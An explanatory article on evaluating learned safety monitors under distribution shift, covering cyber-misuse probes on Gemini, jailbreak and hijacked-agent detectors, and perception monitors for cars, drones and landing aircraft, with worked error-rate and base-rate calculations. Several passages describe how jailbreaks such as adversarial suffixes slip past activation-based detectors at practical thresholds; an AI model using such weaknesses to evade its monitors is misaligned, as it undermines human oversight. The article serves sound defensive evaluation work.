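# Testing Learned Monitors Before Deployment When Conditions Will Differ from Training

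## What a learned monitor does and how its conditions change

A learned monitor is a trained model that watches another system, or some part of the world, and raises an alarm when something looks dangerous. Developers use one when nobody can write a rule that separates dangerous cases from harmless ones, but examples of both exist. They test the monitor before deployment on data they already have, but in use it must handle different users, weather and attackers. Distribution shift is the difference between a monitor's training data and the data it receives in use.

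Three monitors show the range of the field. The first detects when people ask a chatbot for help with a cyberattack. It is a probe, a small classifier that scores each prompt by reading the language model's activations. Activations are the long lists of internal numbers that the model computes as it processes a prompt. Probes add little computation because the model computes the activations anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) explains that the cyber domain is hard because legitimate security work looks a lot like an attack. For example, a student who asks how the 2017 Equifax breach worked uses much the same words as someone planning a similar attack.

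In a car, the monitored system can be a neural network that finds pedestrians, vehicles and lanes in the camera image. The monitor is a separate component that checks whether the car should trust the network's output. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) surveys ways to build such a monitor. It can examine the incoming image, the network's activations, its output, or its agreement with another sensor such as a laser scanner. A simple check on the output looks for detections that flicker, since a real pedestrian does not vanish and reappear from frame to frame. After an alarm, the car usually brakes or hands control back to the driver. Both can be dangerous, because a sudden stop on a motorway can cause a crash and a driver may need longer to react than the situation allows.

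The last example is a baggage detector, which scores X-ray images of suitcases for forbidden items and flags suspicious suitcases for an officer to search. It monitors the world directly, with no other model in between.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

All three monitors can work in the same way. The model computes a score for each prompt, image or bag, and the monitor raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold. The miss rate is the share of dangerous cases that pass without an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that set one off. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, and lowering it does the reverse. Reducing both rates at once requires a better score.

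A miss rate of 10% means the monitor misses 10% of the dangerous cases, and a false-alarm rate of 0.5% means it raises an alarm on 0.5% of the harmless ones. Neither rate gives the share of alarms that are correct, which is usually what the person responding to them wants to know.

Researchers often summarize a monitor's performance with a single number, the AUROC. They lower the threshold from the highest score to the lowest, plot the detection rate (one minus the miss rate) against the false-alarm rate at each step, and measure the area under the curve. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect ranking.

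AUROC is useful for comparing monitors before anyone has chosen a threshold. But it can mislead badly, because it averages over all false-alarm rates, including rates of 30% or 60% that no operator would tolerate. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured how much a detector's AUROC can differ from its performance at a low false-alarm rate. They tested detectors that read a language model's internal signals, on four older open models, against twelve families of jailbreaks (prompts built to get around a model's safety training). For one family, which appends a specially constructed suffix to a harmful request, a detector reached an AUROC of 0.918 on Llama-3 but caught only 0.2% of the attacks when its threshold was set for 5% false alarms.

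The AUROC was high because the attacks outscored most harmless prompts, but almost none scored above the threshold, which was set to flag the top 5% of harmless prompts. On Llama-2, the attack scores were so close together that detection jumped from 11% to 100% as the false-alarm rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. A monitor's test report therefore needs to give the miss rate at a stated false-alarm rate, separately for each kind of attack.

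### When the target is rare

Suppose a chatbot receives one million prompts, 10 of which are real cyberattack attempts. A probe with a 10% miss rate and a 0.5% false-alarm rate catches 9 of the 10 attacks and raises about 5,000 false alarms on the other 999,990 prompts. Only about one alarm in 557 is a real attack.

These error rates are plausible. Two of the probes that Kramár and colleagues tested raised false alarms on 0.5% of ordinary coding prompts and missed 8% and 11% of short attacks.

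Statisticians call the neglect of this effect the base-rate fallacy. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, give the formula. Write π for the share of cases that are attacks, d for the detection rate and f for the false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are right, called precision, is then

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

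With d at 90% and f at 0.5%, the same probe looks excellent or hopeless depending on π alone:

| Attacks per million prompts | Attacks caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 72,000 | 4,600 | 94% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 4,950 | 65% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 4,995 | 15% |
| 10 | 9 | 5,000 | 0.18% |

Researchers use the share in the top row. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of language models, assumes that about 8% of real-world queries are malicious. That figure covers all malicious queries, and the share of serious cyberattacks is presumably far smaller.

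Rearranging the formula shows that for at least half of the alarms to be right, d divided by f must be at least (1 − π)/π. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on tools that predict violence, shows that at a base rate of 1%, a tool must flag true cases at a rate at least 99 times its rate for false ones. The probe in the example has a ratio of 180, which is high enough. At ten attacks in a million, the required ratio is 99,999. With the miss rate unchanged, the probe's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 0.5% to about 0.0009%.

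Whether 5,000 false alarms are too many depends on what each alarm triggers. If an alarm sends the prompt to a larger, slower model for a second check, the false alarms add little cost, because they make up only half a percent of the traffic. If it locks an account or goes to an analyst for review, the system is probably unusable. In the car, a camera that delivers ten frames a second produces 36,000 an hour, so a monitor that judges each frame with a false-alarm rate of 0.5% would raise 180 false alarms in that hour. Many would come in clusters, but even a few needless emergency stops would be too many.

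Published tests rarely resemble these conditions. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked agents. These agents are language models that call tools such as mail clients and payment services, and that an attacker controls by planting instructions in what they read. In the test sets that also contained normal samples, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples, and no evaluation varied that share. One of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues tested themselves had a respectable AUROC of 0.879, but if 2% of sessions were attacks, only 7.6% of its alarms would be right, or about 12 false alarms for every true one.

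Precision also depends on the kind of harmless case. That detector flagged 12% of plainly benign sessions and 39% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that resemble attacks. At the same 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were plainly benign and 3.9% if all were hard negatives. A false-alarm rate means little unless we know which harmless cases it was measured on. A probe tested on recipe requests and holiday plans could raise few false alarms in testing and then many on a security company's account.

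### Kinds of shift

Ferreira and colleagues sort the inputs that can lead a car's vision network astray, and most of their scheme carries over to other monitors.

In a covariate shift, the content of the scene stays familiar but its appearance changes. Fog, snow, darkness, and noise or dead pixels from a failing camera all cause this. A baggage detector would face the same problem if an airport bought a new scanner that showed an ordinary knife in a different contrast. Engineers have some remedies, such as filtering noise out of an image or switching to a backup sensor.

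Those remedies do nothing against a semantic shift, in which a known kind of object appears in an unfamiliar form. The survey's examples are a truck lying on its side and a pedestrian detector trained on summer images that encounters people in winter clothes. The image is sharp in both cases.

Novelty is a larger change than semantic shift because the object belongs to none of the model's categories. Cityscapes, a widely used dataset of street scenes, has no category for dogs, so a network trained on it cannot correctly label a dog crossing the road. The boundary between semantic shift and novelty depends on the list of categories. If the network had an "animal" category trained on cats and horses, the same dog would be an unfamiliar example of a known category.

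The survey puts adversarial inputs, which someone has altered on purpose to make the model fail, in a separate class. For example, someone might paint black lines on a road so that a car detects them as a lane. Such attacks on cars are unusual, but probes for cyber misuse and baggage detectors exist to catch people who try to get past them.

That scheme omits the change behind the table above, in which the target becomes rarer or more common. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, a documentation page for a data-checking software toolkit, calls this label shift and gives the example of a model trained on equal numbers of target and non-target images, then deployed where targets are rare. DataEval uses "covariate shift" more broadly than the survey does, for any change in the inputs that leaves the correct label for each input the same. It also lists concept drift, where the correct label changes,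 as when a new vehicle variant looks like an existing class but belongs in a different one.

These distinctions matter because the shifts affect different metrics. If attacks become more or less frequent but the attacks and the harmless prompts otherwise look the same, the distribution of scores within each group doesn't change. The miss rate and false-alarm rate measured in testing still hold, and a developer can use the formula to compute the new precision from an estimate of the new frequency. Fog and winter coats can change the scores themselves, so both error rates may change. No formula gives the new rates, so the developer has to measure them, for example on foggy images. With novelty, measurement may be impossible before deployment, because a developer cannot collect pictures of a weapon that does not exist yet.

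### A batch of data and a single input

A distribution shift detector is easy to confuse with a monitor that raises alarms about individual cases. The detector statistically tests whether a batch of recent inputs differs from a reference sample of the training data. An operator might run it on a week of images from a fleet of cars and find that they no longer resemble the images the network learned from. That result can't be used to decide when one car should brake, which requires a monitor that scores each image individually. Researchers disagree about whether an alarm from such a monitor should mean that the image is unfamiliar or that the network's output is wrong.

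Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) ran the standard comparison of batch methods in *Failing Loudly*. They simulated shifts in two collections of small images, by altering some images with noise, rotations or adversarial changes or by leaving out classes, and checked how often each method detected the shift. The best method overall passes the original and shifted samples through an ordinary image classifier and compares the class probabilities. For each class, it measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, using a stricter significance level to account for the number of comparisons. It detected 19% of the simulated shifts with 10 images and 79% with 10,000. When only a tenth of the images had changed, it detected 66% of the shifts with 10,000 images.

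A batch test is very unlikely to detect ten attacks in a million prompts. DataEval's documentation notes more generally that a batch may pass even though it contains a few genuine anomalies, because they are too diluted to affect the result. It treats batch tests and single-input scores as complementary, with neither sufficient alone, so the division of labour from 2018 still holds.

Batch tests can also be too sensitive. Rabanser and colleagues detected a difference between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Most people in the field would have assumed the split was random, but the sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right. The researchers' own check for harmful shifts classed the difference as harmless. With enough data, a test can find some difference between almost any two samples, so one of DataEval's detectors treats every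 batch as if it held at most 75 items to avoid being triggered by trivial differences.

### What a held-out test set estimates

The usual way to test a trained model is to set aside a random part of the data, train on the rest, and measure the error rates on the part set aside. This guards against the risk that the model has memorised its training examples. The random split also makes the statistics simple. If a probe misses 100 of 1,000 held-out attacks, the miss rate is 10%, with a 95% margin of error of about two percentage points.

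That margin describes only how much the estimate would vary if the developers drew another 1,000 attacks from the same source. If attacks in service come from a different source, the true miss rate there could be anything, and ten times as many held-out attacks would only make the estimate for the old source more precise. Rabanser and colleagues point out that, in theory, a shift can degrade performance by any amount without further assumptions.

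The size of the gap depends on what the model has learned. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes on 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUROC of 0.997 on held-out prompts from the same datasets. The AUROC fell to 0.912 when Fomin withheld one whole dataset at a time, trained on the others and tested on the one withheld. Across four models, the drop from ordinary cross-validation, which like the first test uses prompts from the training datasets, ranged from 8 to 16.5 points.

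The gap probably arises because many of these datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe can do well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. Enron's company emails, for example, are harmless and differ in style from a collection of jailbreaks. A random split leaves the same cues in the training and test data, so a probe that relies on them still scores well. Fomin, who works for the security company Zenity, also trained a classifier to name the source dataset of each prompt, and it was right 96.6% of the time. Single-class datasets don't fully explain the gap, however, because it persisted among datasets that contained both kinds of prompt.

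Thresholds, like scores, become less reliable when conditions change. Developers usually set a threshold by running the monitor on harmless examples and choosing the score that only, say, 5% of them exceed. Tehabsim and colleagues did this with 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. On held-out Dolly prompts, the false-alarm rate of the detector they studied most closely stayed near 5%. On prompts that real users had typed into chatbots, it rose to between 12% and 27%, depending on the language model, because real users' prompts tend to score higher than curated instructions. Setting the threshold on real users' prompts brought the rate back to about 5%, but on Llama-2 it also reduced average detection from 96.5% to 57%.

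## What a monitor should be scored on

The miss rate is the share of cases that should raise an alarm but don't, so measuring it requires first deciding which cases should raise one. This is simple for a baggage detector, because a bag either contains a forbidden item or doesn't. It is harder for a monitor that checks another model, such as the one for a car's vision network. Researchers score these monitors against three different targets.

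In out-of-distribution detection, the monitor should flag every input that differs from the network's training data. In error detection, it should flag every input that the network gets wrong. A test can also score the monitor on danger to the whole system, counting an alarm as correct only if the car would otherwise have caused harm.

Unfamiliar images, network errors and harm often occur together. In thick fog, for example, the image is unfamiliar, the network misses a pedestrian and the car hits her. But the network might find the pedestrian despite the fog, or miss one on a clear day. And missing a pedestrian causes no harm if she is walking away from the road.

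Suppose a network classifies 1,000 images, of which 100 are foggy and unlike anything in its training data. It misclassifies 40 of the foggy images and 20 of the 900 clear ones. A perfect out-of-distribution detector flags the 100 foggy images and nothing else. It catches 40 of the 60 errors, misses the other 20, and discards 60 correct answers.

Now suppose an imperfect error detector flags 36 of the errors and 5 of the correct answers on foggy images, and 12 of the errors and 25 of the correct answers on clear ones.

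| | Perfect out-of-distribution detector | Imperfect error detector |
|---|---|---|
| Foggy images flagged (of 100) | 100 | 41 |
| Clear images flagged (of 900) | 0 | 37 |
| Errors caught (of 60) | 40 | 48 |
| Correct answers discarded (of 940) | 60 | 30 |

The error detector scores poorly when tested on detecting unfamiliar inputs, because it misses 59 of the 100 foggy images, but it beats the perfect out-of-distribution detector on both counts when tested on detecting errors.

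### What a perfect out-of-distribution detector misses

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) checked whether this happens with real networks. They used three collections of small images: CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, which show objects in 10 and 100 categories, and SVHN, which shows house numbers. They paired each collection with nine sets of unfamiliar images. Three sets contained novel objects from other collections, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated versions of the original test images, and three contained the original test images after adversarial attacks. Testing each pairing with two network architectures gave 54 scenarios.

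The researchers first worked out how many errors a perfect out-of-distribution detector would catch. Nobody has built one, but they could simulate its alarms because they knew which set each image came from. Novel objects should be the easiest case, because none of the answers the network can give is right, so every alarm is justified. Even so, the simulated detector caught a median of less than 93% of the errors, and the ones it missed were on familiar images. For altered images and adversarial attacks, it missed a larger share of the errors and also discarded many correct answers.

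The figure for novel objects also depends on how many of them the test contains. If a share u of the inputs is unfamiliar, and the network's error rate is a on unfamiliar inputs and b on familiar ones, a perfect out-of-distribution detector catches this share of the errors:

ua / (ua + (1 − u)b).

If a network is wrong on every novel object and on 5% of familiar ones, a detector that flags all the novel objects and nothing else catches 95% of the errors when half the images are novel. When 1% are novel, it catches 17%, because most of the errors are on familiar images. A test set with many novel objects would therefore make the detector look far more useful than it would be on an ordinary road.

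Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors, pair by pair, across the 54 scenarios. Two of the monitors used the network's activations and four used scores from its output. The comparisons came out differently for detecting errors than for detecting unfamiliar images. A monitor called Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the activations of training images and flags anything that falls outside them, clearly had the highest detection rate for errors but no such lead for unfamiliar images. A developer who picked a monitor by how well it detected unfamiliar images could easily pick the wrong one.

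The images were small, and the monitors dated from 2017 to 2021. Every monitor except Outside-the-Box, which needs no threshold, ran at the threshold that best balanced detection and precision in the test. Nobody knows that threshold in advance. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the target affects the ranking than of how well any of these monitors would work in service.

"Out-of-distribution" is also hard to define. Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR10 test images in three steps, and the network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the original images to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. It's unclear at which step the images become out-of-distribution, so a test designer has to choose one. Error detection avoids this problem, at least where each image has an agreed label, because the network's answer is either right or wrong.

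Choosing errors as the target also affects how developers should build the monitor. They usually fit it to the network's entire training set, which they treat as normal. But one of the networks misclassified 127 of its own 50,000 training images, and a monitor fitted to those images learns to accept them. Leaving such images out raised the share of errors caught by a simple version of Outside-the-Box from 75% to 77% on average, with almost no loss of precision. The gain was small but consistent across the scenarios.

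*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a later study of how to choose monitor thresholds, also defines a good monitor as one that rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, whether or not the input resembles the training data.

The terms are still unsettled, though. Guérin and colleagues call error detection "out-of-model-scope detection", where a model's scope is the set of inputs it gets right. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses the same term, but counts an input as in scope if the network's internal representation contains the meaningful features that its final stage relies on. Under that definition, a monitor should reject a correct estimate of an aircraft's position if those features are absent. A test that only compares the network's answers with the right ones would count that rejection as a false alarm.

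### Danger to the whole system

Error detection treats every error alike, but errors have different consequences. A car that reads a 30 km/h sign as 20 drives too slowly, while one that reads a stop sign as a speed limit may drive into crossing traffic. Similarly, an attack prompt that the cyber probe misses does little harm if the language model refuses to answer it.

Guérin and other researchers proposed three measures in 2022 that can take this into account. They compare the system with the monitor to the same system without it. To use them, a tester first has to define two scores. The safety return, S, describes how safely things go after the network's prediction, and the mission return, M, describes how much of its job the system gets done. Averaged over all the test inputs, the measures are:

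- safety gain = S with the monitor − S without it
- residual hazard = the best possible S − S with the monitor
- availability cost = M without the monitor − M with it.

In the simplest version, every error that gets through costs one unit of safety and every correct answer that the monitor rejects costs one unit of the mission. With n inputs, the formulas become:

- safety gain = errors flagged / n
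- residual hazard = errors missed / n
- availability cost = correct answers flagged / n.

In the fog example, the perfect out-of-distribution detector has a safety gain of 40/1,000 = 0.04, a residual hazard of 0.02 and an availability cost of 0.06. The safety gain and residual hazard add up to the network's own error rate of 0.06. Dividing the residual hazard by that error rate gives the detector's miss rate for errors, one third.

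So the simple version only restates the usual error rates. The measures become more useful when the returns reflect what happens to the vehicle, as in a driving simulation by the same researchers. A pedestrian steps out from between parked cars, and an emergency brake stops the car if the vision network detects someone in its path. The monitor triggers the same brake if the image contrast drops too low or a detected object appears suddenly. The researchers ran the scene 53 times, for 220 frames each, with different kinds of image damage such as smoke, sun flare and rain.

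They first scored the monitor on the network's errors, frame by frame:

| Target | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network errors | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The top row describes a good monitor. The network was wrong on 0.187 + 0.060 = 24.7% of frames, and the monitor caught about three quarters of those errors. It raised false alarms on about 9% of the frames that the network got right.

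For the bottom row, a collision counted as −1 for safety, and each frame in which the car was moving counted as 1 for the mission. Without the monitor, the car would have hit the pedestrian in 15% of the runs, or about 8 of the 53. The monitor prevented half of these collisions, so the safety gain and the residual hazard are both 4/53, or about 0.075. The availability cost of 0.8 means the monitor eliminated 80% of the driving time, about 176 of the 220 frames in an average run.

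That loss is so high because an alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run. A false alarm at frame 20 counts as one bad frame in the top row and as 200 lost frames in the bottom row, so the frame-by-frame scores didn't reveal the problem. The 80% doesn't predict the loss in ordinary traffic, where most images are undamaged and a car can drive on after stopping.

The simulated car also stopped instantly. A real car needs time and distance to stop, so an alarm can be correct and still come too late. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024) therefore requires a monitor to predict a violation early enough for the system or its user to act. It also argues that the monitor needs information about the system's situation, because the same output can be harmless in one situation and dangerous in another.

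A false alarm can reduce safety as well as availability. The same researchers tested a drone that has lost track of its position and has to choose a place to land. Its monitor re-examines each candidate landing zone at full image resolution. If the monitor rejects all of them, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is. The monitor's safety gain was 0.805 when scored on detecting unsafe zones, but only 0.108 when scored on where the drone landed, because the monitor sometimes rejected the only safe zone. With enough such rejections, the safety gain would be negative, meaning the drone would be safer without the monitor.

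Unfamiliar conditions, for their part, need not be dangerous at all. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, show this with a standard exercise in which a controller balances a pole on a moving cart. They trained a small neural network to do this, then changed the gravity, the length of the pole or its mass, and ran 100 simulations for each setting. A run was safe if the pole stayed within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre for 20 steps. Its safety margin was the smallest value, over those steps, of

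min(12 − |angle|, 2.4 − |position|),

which is positive as long as the run is safe.

In many settings the cart and pole moved very differently than in training, yet the margin stayed high. The controller performed well when the pole's mass changed. It tended to do worse under stronger gravity and over a certain range of pole lengths, so unfamiliar motion was only sometimes a sign of poor performance.

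Lin and colleagues propose a monitor that predicts the system's path over the next moments and raises an alarm if the safety margin is about to run out. They tested it on simulated collisions of small and full-size race cars. Their approach addresses the real concern directly, but it assumes the monitor has error-free data on the map, the car's state and the position of every obstacle. A car that relies on cameras gets much of that information from the network the monitor is supposed to check.

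### The case for scoring unfamiliarity

Despite these objections, researchers still score monitors on detecting unfamiliar inputs, mainly because scoring error detection requires the right answer for every test input. Public image collections come with labels, but a month of recordings from a fleet of cars does not, and somebody would have to mark every pedestrian in every frame. To score the detection of unfamiliar inputs, a developer only needs to know where the images came from, so she can send a car into fog and use every frame as a test case.

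An unfamiliarity detector can also respond to failures that nobody predicted, because it compares inputs with the training data and needs no examples of errors. A monitor trained on known errors may learn to recognise only those. And a network's right answer on an image unlike any in its training data may be luck, so it is a poor reason to trust the next answer.

A test on runway images provides some support for this view. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, trained a network to find the runway in images from a landing aircraft, then added noise, blur, fog and excess brightness to the test images. They compared two monitors. The first uses only the image and flags it if its brightness, saturation, amount of edges or entropy (how varied the pixels are) is extreme compared with the training images. The second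 checks values inside the network and flags those outside the range it recorded for correct detections.

With a medium amount of noise, the network was wrong on 60% of the images. The image monitor caught all of these errors, and the network monitor caught about 6%. Dario and colleagues suggest that the noise also disrupts the network monitor, because it depends on the network's internal values. The image monitor uses simple image statistics, which don't depend on those values.

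But the image monitor caught every error by rejecting every image, including the 40% on which the network was right. In the heaviest fog, it rejected 95% of the images although the network was right on 71%. It also caught only about 16% of the errors under a medium amount of frosted blur, which hardly changed its four statistics. Dario and colleagues consider the high rejection rates acceptable because such damage is rare in practice. That seems reasonable for a failing camera, and also for fog in this case, since they designed the system for clear daylight only.

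Most of these arguments concern how to build a monitor, which is a separate choice from how to score it. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) lists comparison with the training distribution as one way to detect wrong predictions, alongside estimating the model's uncertainty and training a separate confidence score. A developer can build an unfamiliarity detector without examples of errors and then score it on whatever labelled errors she has, as Dario and colleagues did with their image monitor.

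Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces*, also call unfamiliarity a valuable proxy but score their monitors on errors. Their monitors record the usual range of each neuron's activation and raise an alarm if too many neurons fall outside it. They set the thresholds so that 90% of the familiar images that the network classified correctly would not raise an alarm.

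On a network that reads German traffic signs, the main new version of the monitor flagged 75% of images of unrelated objects, such as planes and birds, but only 50% of the real signs that the network misread. On CIFAR10, it caught 22% of the network's errors on familiar images. An earlier, simpler design caught as little as 5% when it used the same layer of the network, which is worse than flagging 10% of the images at random. Testing with only unrelated objects would not have revealed how many errors on familiar images the monitors miss.

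Without labels, a developer may only be able to score how well the monitor detects unfamiliar conditions. That score measures how often the monitor detects fog, for example, but not how many of the network's errors it would catch. Scoring on labelled errors is also limited, because the labels cover only failures that someone has already recorded.

### The measures in recent work

Later papers have applied the measures from 2022 to other systems. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses them for a driving monitor because accuracy, recall and precision treat every misperception as equally hazardous. *Online Safety Analysis for LLMs* (2024) uses them for monitors of language models, and adds AUROC and the time the monitor takes.

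Dario and colleagues used the simple version, in which every wrong image counts the same, for a second test on 2,212 undamaged runway images. The network was wrong on 20.2% of them, meaning it missed the runway, outlined it too loosely or detected one that wasn't there. The researchers added a third monitor that ignores the image and checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the range the system was designed for. The last column of the table, added here for comparison, gives the safety gain from rejecting the same number of images at random, which is the share of images rejected multiplied by 0.202.

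| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Safety gain from random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft position and angle | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.041 |
| Image statistics | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.039 |
| Values inside the network | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 0.021 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 0.082 |

The three individual monitors have about the same safety gain on these images, but they differ when compared with random rejection. The network monitor catches nearly twice as many errors as random rejection would, while the position check and the image statistics hardly do better than chance. This is the reverse of the result on noisy images, and it supports Dario and colleagues' advice to use image statistics first to remove damaged images and then the network monitor to judge the rest.

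Together, the three monitors remove almost half of the errors, but only by rejecting 41% of the images. The network is still wrong on 0.105/0.592 = 17.7% of the images they accept, compared with 20.2% without any monitor. An aircraft that relied on the accepted images would be only slightly safer per image, and it would have far fewer images to use.

Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use and that combinations of monitors need a broader set of measures than these three. A tester could easily add the random baseline and the error rate among accepted inputs, since the table already contains the numbers needed to calculate both.

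## Test sets built to differ from the training data

Before deployment, developers build test sets that differ from the training data in ways they choose, such as adding fog or a new kind of prompt, and measure the monitor's error rates again. A random held-out set can't show how the monitor will perform under these conditions.

The cheapest way is to alter data they already have. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, give a recipe and apply it to 4,110 photographs of German speed-limit signs. To add haze, they mixed every pixel x with a haze colour C:

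new pixel = (1 − ε)x + εC.

The number ε sets the strength of the haze, from 0, which leaves the photograph unchanged, to 1, which leaves only haze. To add blur, the researchers replaced each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. They combined five levels of haze with five levels of blur, counting zero as a level, which gave 25 versions of each photograph and 102,750 images in all. After inspecting the images, they weakened both effects to keep the pictures realistic. Neither effect changes which sign a photograph shows, so nobody had to label the new images.

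The network that reads the signs was at least 70% accurate on 15 of the 25 versions, between 40% and 70% accurate on seven, and less than 40% accurate on three. Vardal and colleagues trained a monitor to recognise which of these three groups an image came from, so that the car could drive normally, slow down or stop. The monitor identified the correct group for 92% of the test images.

A monitor that always answered "drive normally" would have been right on 60% of the test images. These images also had the same kinds and levels of haze and blur as the training images, and the random split almost certainly put different versions of the same photograph in both sets. The 92% is therefore an ordinary held-out result, even though every test image looks degraded. To test how the monitor handles a shift, the developers would have to make the training and test conditions differ, for example by training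 it on haze alone and testing it on blur.

Developers can also withhold whole categories or sources. They can train on nine kinds of object and test on a tenth kind, or take the unfamiliar images from another collection. For monitors of language models, they can withhold a whole dataset of prompts, as Fomin did with his 18 datasets. For six of these, he compared a probe's accuracy on the dataset's own test split with its accuracy when that dataset was missing from training. The loss ranged from 1.2 to 25.4 percentage points, so a developer who withheld only one dataset might have seen almost no problem or a severe one. Standard remedies, such as reweighting the training examples or balancing the classes, didn't eliminate the loss.

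Finally, developers can change the form of the text. They might train a probe on short, single questions and test it on long documents or on conversations in which the harmful request emerges over several turns.

### Three image monitors on 79 datasets

An early benchmark, *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021), combined several of these methods to test three monitors on 79 datasets. The datasets covered five categories of shift: new classes of object, noise, severe sensor faults, adversarial changes, and what the researchers call distributional shift, which includes rotation, snow and fog. Each dataset mixed shifted images with ordinary ones.

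The monitored system was LeNet, a small image classifier whose design was already decades old. One monitor reconstructed each incoming image and raised an alarm if the reconstruction differed too much from the original. Another, Outside-the-Box, checked the network's activations. The last, ODIN, rescaled the network's confidence in its answer to separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones, then checked the result.

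Ferreira and colleagues summarized each result with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a monitor that is always right, 0 for one that guesses at random and −1 for one that is always wrong. On new classes, the three monitors scored between 0.01 and 0.23. The scores of the reconstruction monitor under other shifts varied far more:

| Images | Rotation | Heavy snow | Heavy fog |
|---|---|---|---|
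| German traffic signs | 0.00 | 0.81 | −0.28 |
| CIFAR10 objects | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.47 |

The monitor worked well on traffic signs in snow but did worse than chance on them in fog. On everyday objects, it was useless in snow and fairly good in fog. A good score in one kind of weather didn't predict a good score in the other, and the pattern differed between the two collections of images.

Across all 79 datasets, no monitor was significantly better than the others, and Ferreira and colleagues concluded that the monitors were no more accurate than random guessing. The monitors also lowered scores on ordinary images, because every false alarm cancelled a correct answer. On unaltered traffic signs, the network scored 0.96 alone and between 0.50 and 0.64 with a monitor.

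The published miss rates and false-alarm rates are harder to use. For ODIN on CIFAR10, the miss rate is 81% under rotation, snow and fog, while the false-alarm rate is 32%, 8% and 21% respectively. Only the shifted images differ between these tests, so the miss rate should vary and the false-alarm rate should stay the same. Ferreira and colleagues may have swapped the two rates, which would not change the correlation coefficient.

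Some of the poor results probably come from the thresholds. The researchers set them using only ordinary images, because a developer can't count on having examples of the shift in advance. ODIN's designers had used unfamiliar images to tune it. ODIN divides the network's outputs by 1,000 before turning them into confidences, which makes the confidences almost equal. With 43 kinds of traffic sign, they all lie close to 1/43, or 0.0233. Ferreira and colleagues set the threshold at 0.0237, the lowest confidence on any training image. This is so close to 1/43 that a slight change in the images can move nearly all the scores to one side of the threshold.

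The methods are old, but the difficulty of setting a threshold without examples of the shift remains, and it affects far newer monitors.

### The Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, built some of the most thorough shifted test sets for a monitor of a language model. They trained their cyber probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the work informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini. The researchers divided their data as follows:

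| Data | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | yes | yes | yes |
| Short benign security questions | yes | no | yes |
| Benign security conversations over several turns | yes | no | yes |
| Ordinary long prompts | no | no | yes |
| Short attacks | yes | yes | yes |
| Attacks over several turns | yes | no | yes |
| Long prompts that contain an attack | no | no | yes |
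| Jailbreaks (two sets) | no | no | yes |

Developers use validation data to choose settings such as the threshold. No prompt appears in more than one column, and even the rows with three entries contain a shift. For example, the ordinary short prompts for training came from one Google product, and those for validation and testing came from another. None of the validation prompts in this group were about coding, and all of the test prompts were.

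The ordinary long prompts average more than 900,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Kramár and colleagues made them by surrounding short coding questions with code from related public repositories. They made the long attacks similarly, by placing a harmful request at the start of the code, at the end, or just before the last repository. They removed 1,711 of the 2,147 long attacks because their harmful requests also appeared in the training data.

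To choose a threshold, they minimised a weighted average of the error rates:

weighted error = Σ(weight × error rate) / Σ(weights).

False alarms on ordinary traffic have a weight of 50, misses a weight of 5, and false alarms on benign security questions a weight of 2. Attacks are rare, so false alarms on ordinary traffic matter most, whereas an occasional alarm on a security question is acceptable. The validation data contains only ordinary short prompts and short attacks, so with false-alarm rate f and miss rate m, the threshold minimises

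(50f + 5m)/55.

One extra percentage point of false alarms counts as much as ten percentage points of misses. The weight of 2 is not used until the test.

The weights are a judgement, and they strongly affect the error rates. In an earlier version, Kramár and colleagues gave misses a weight of 1, which they later raised because the probes were missing too many attacks. Under the later weights, the design they eventually selected missed 8.58% of short attacks, down from 16.71%, but its false-alarm rate on short security questions rose from 2.01% to 6.71%.

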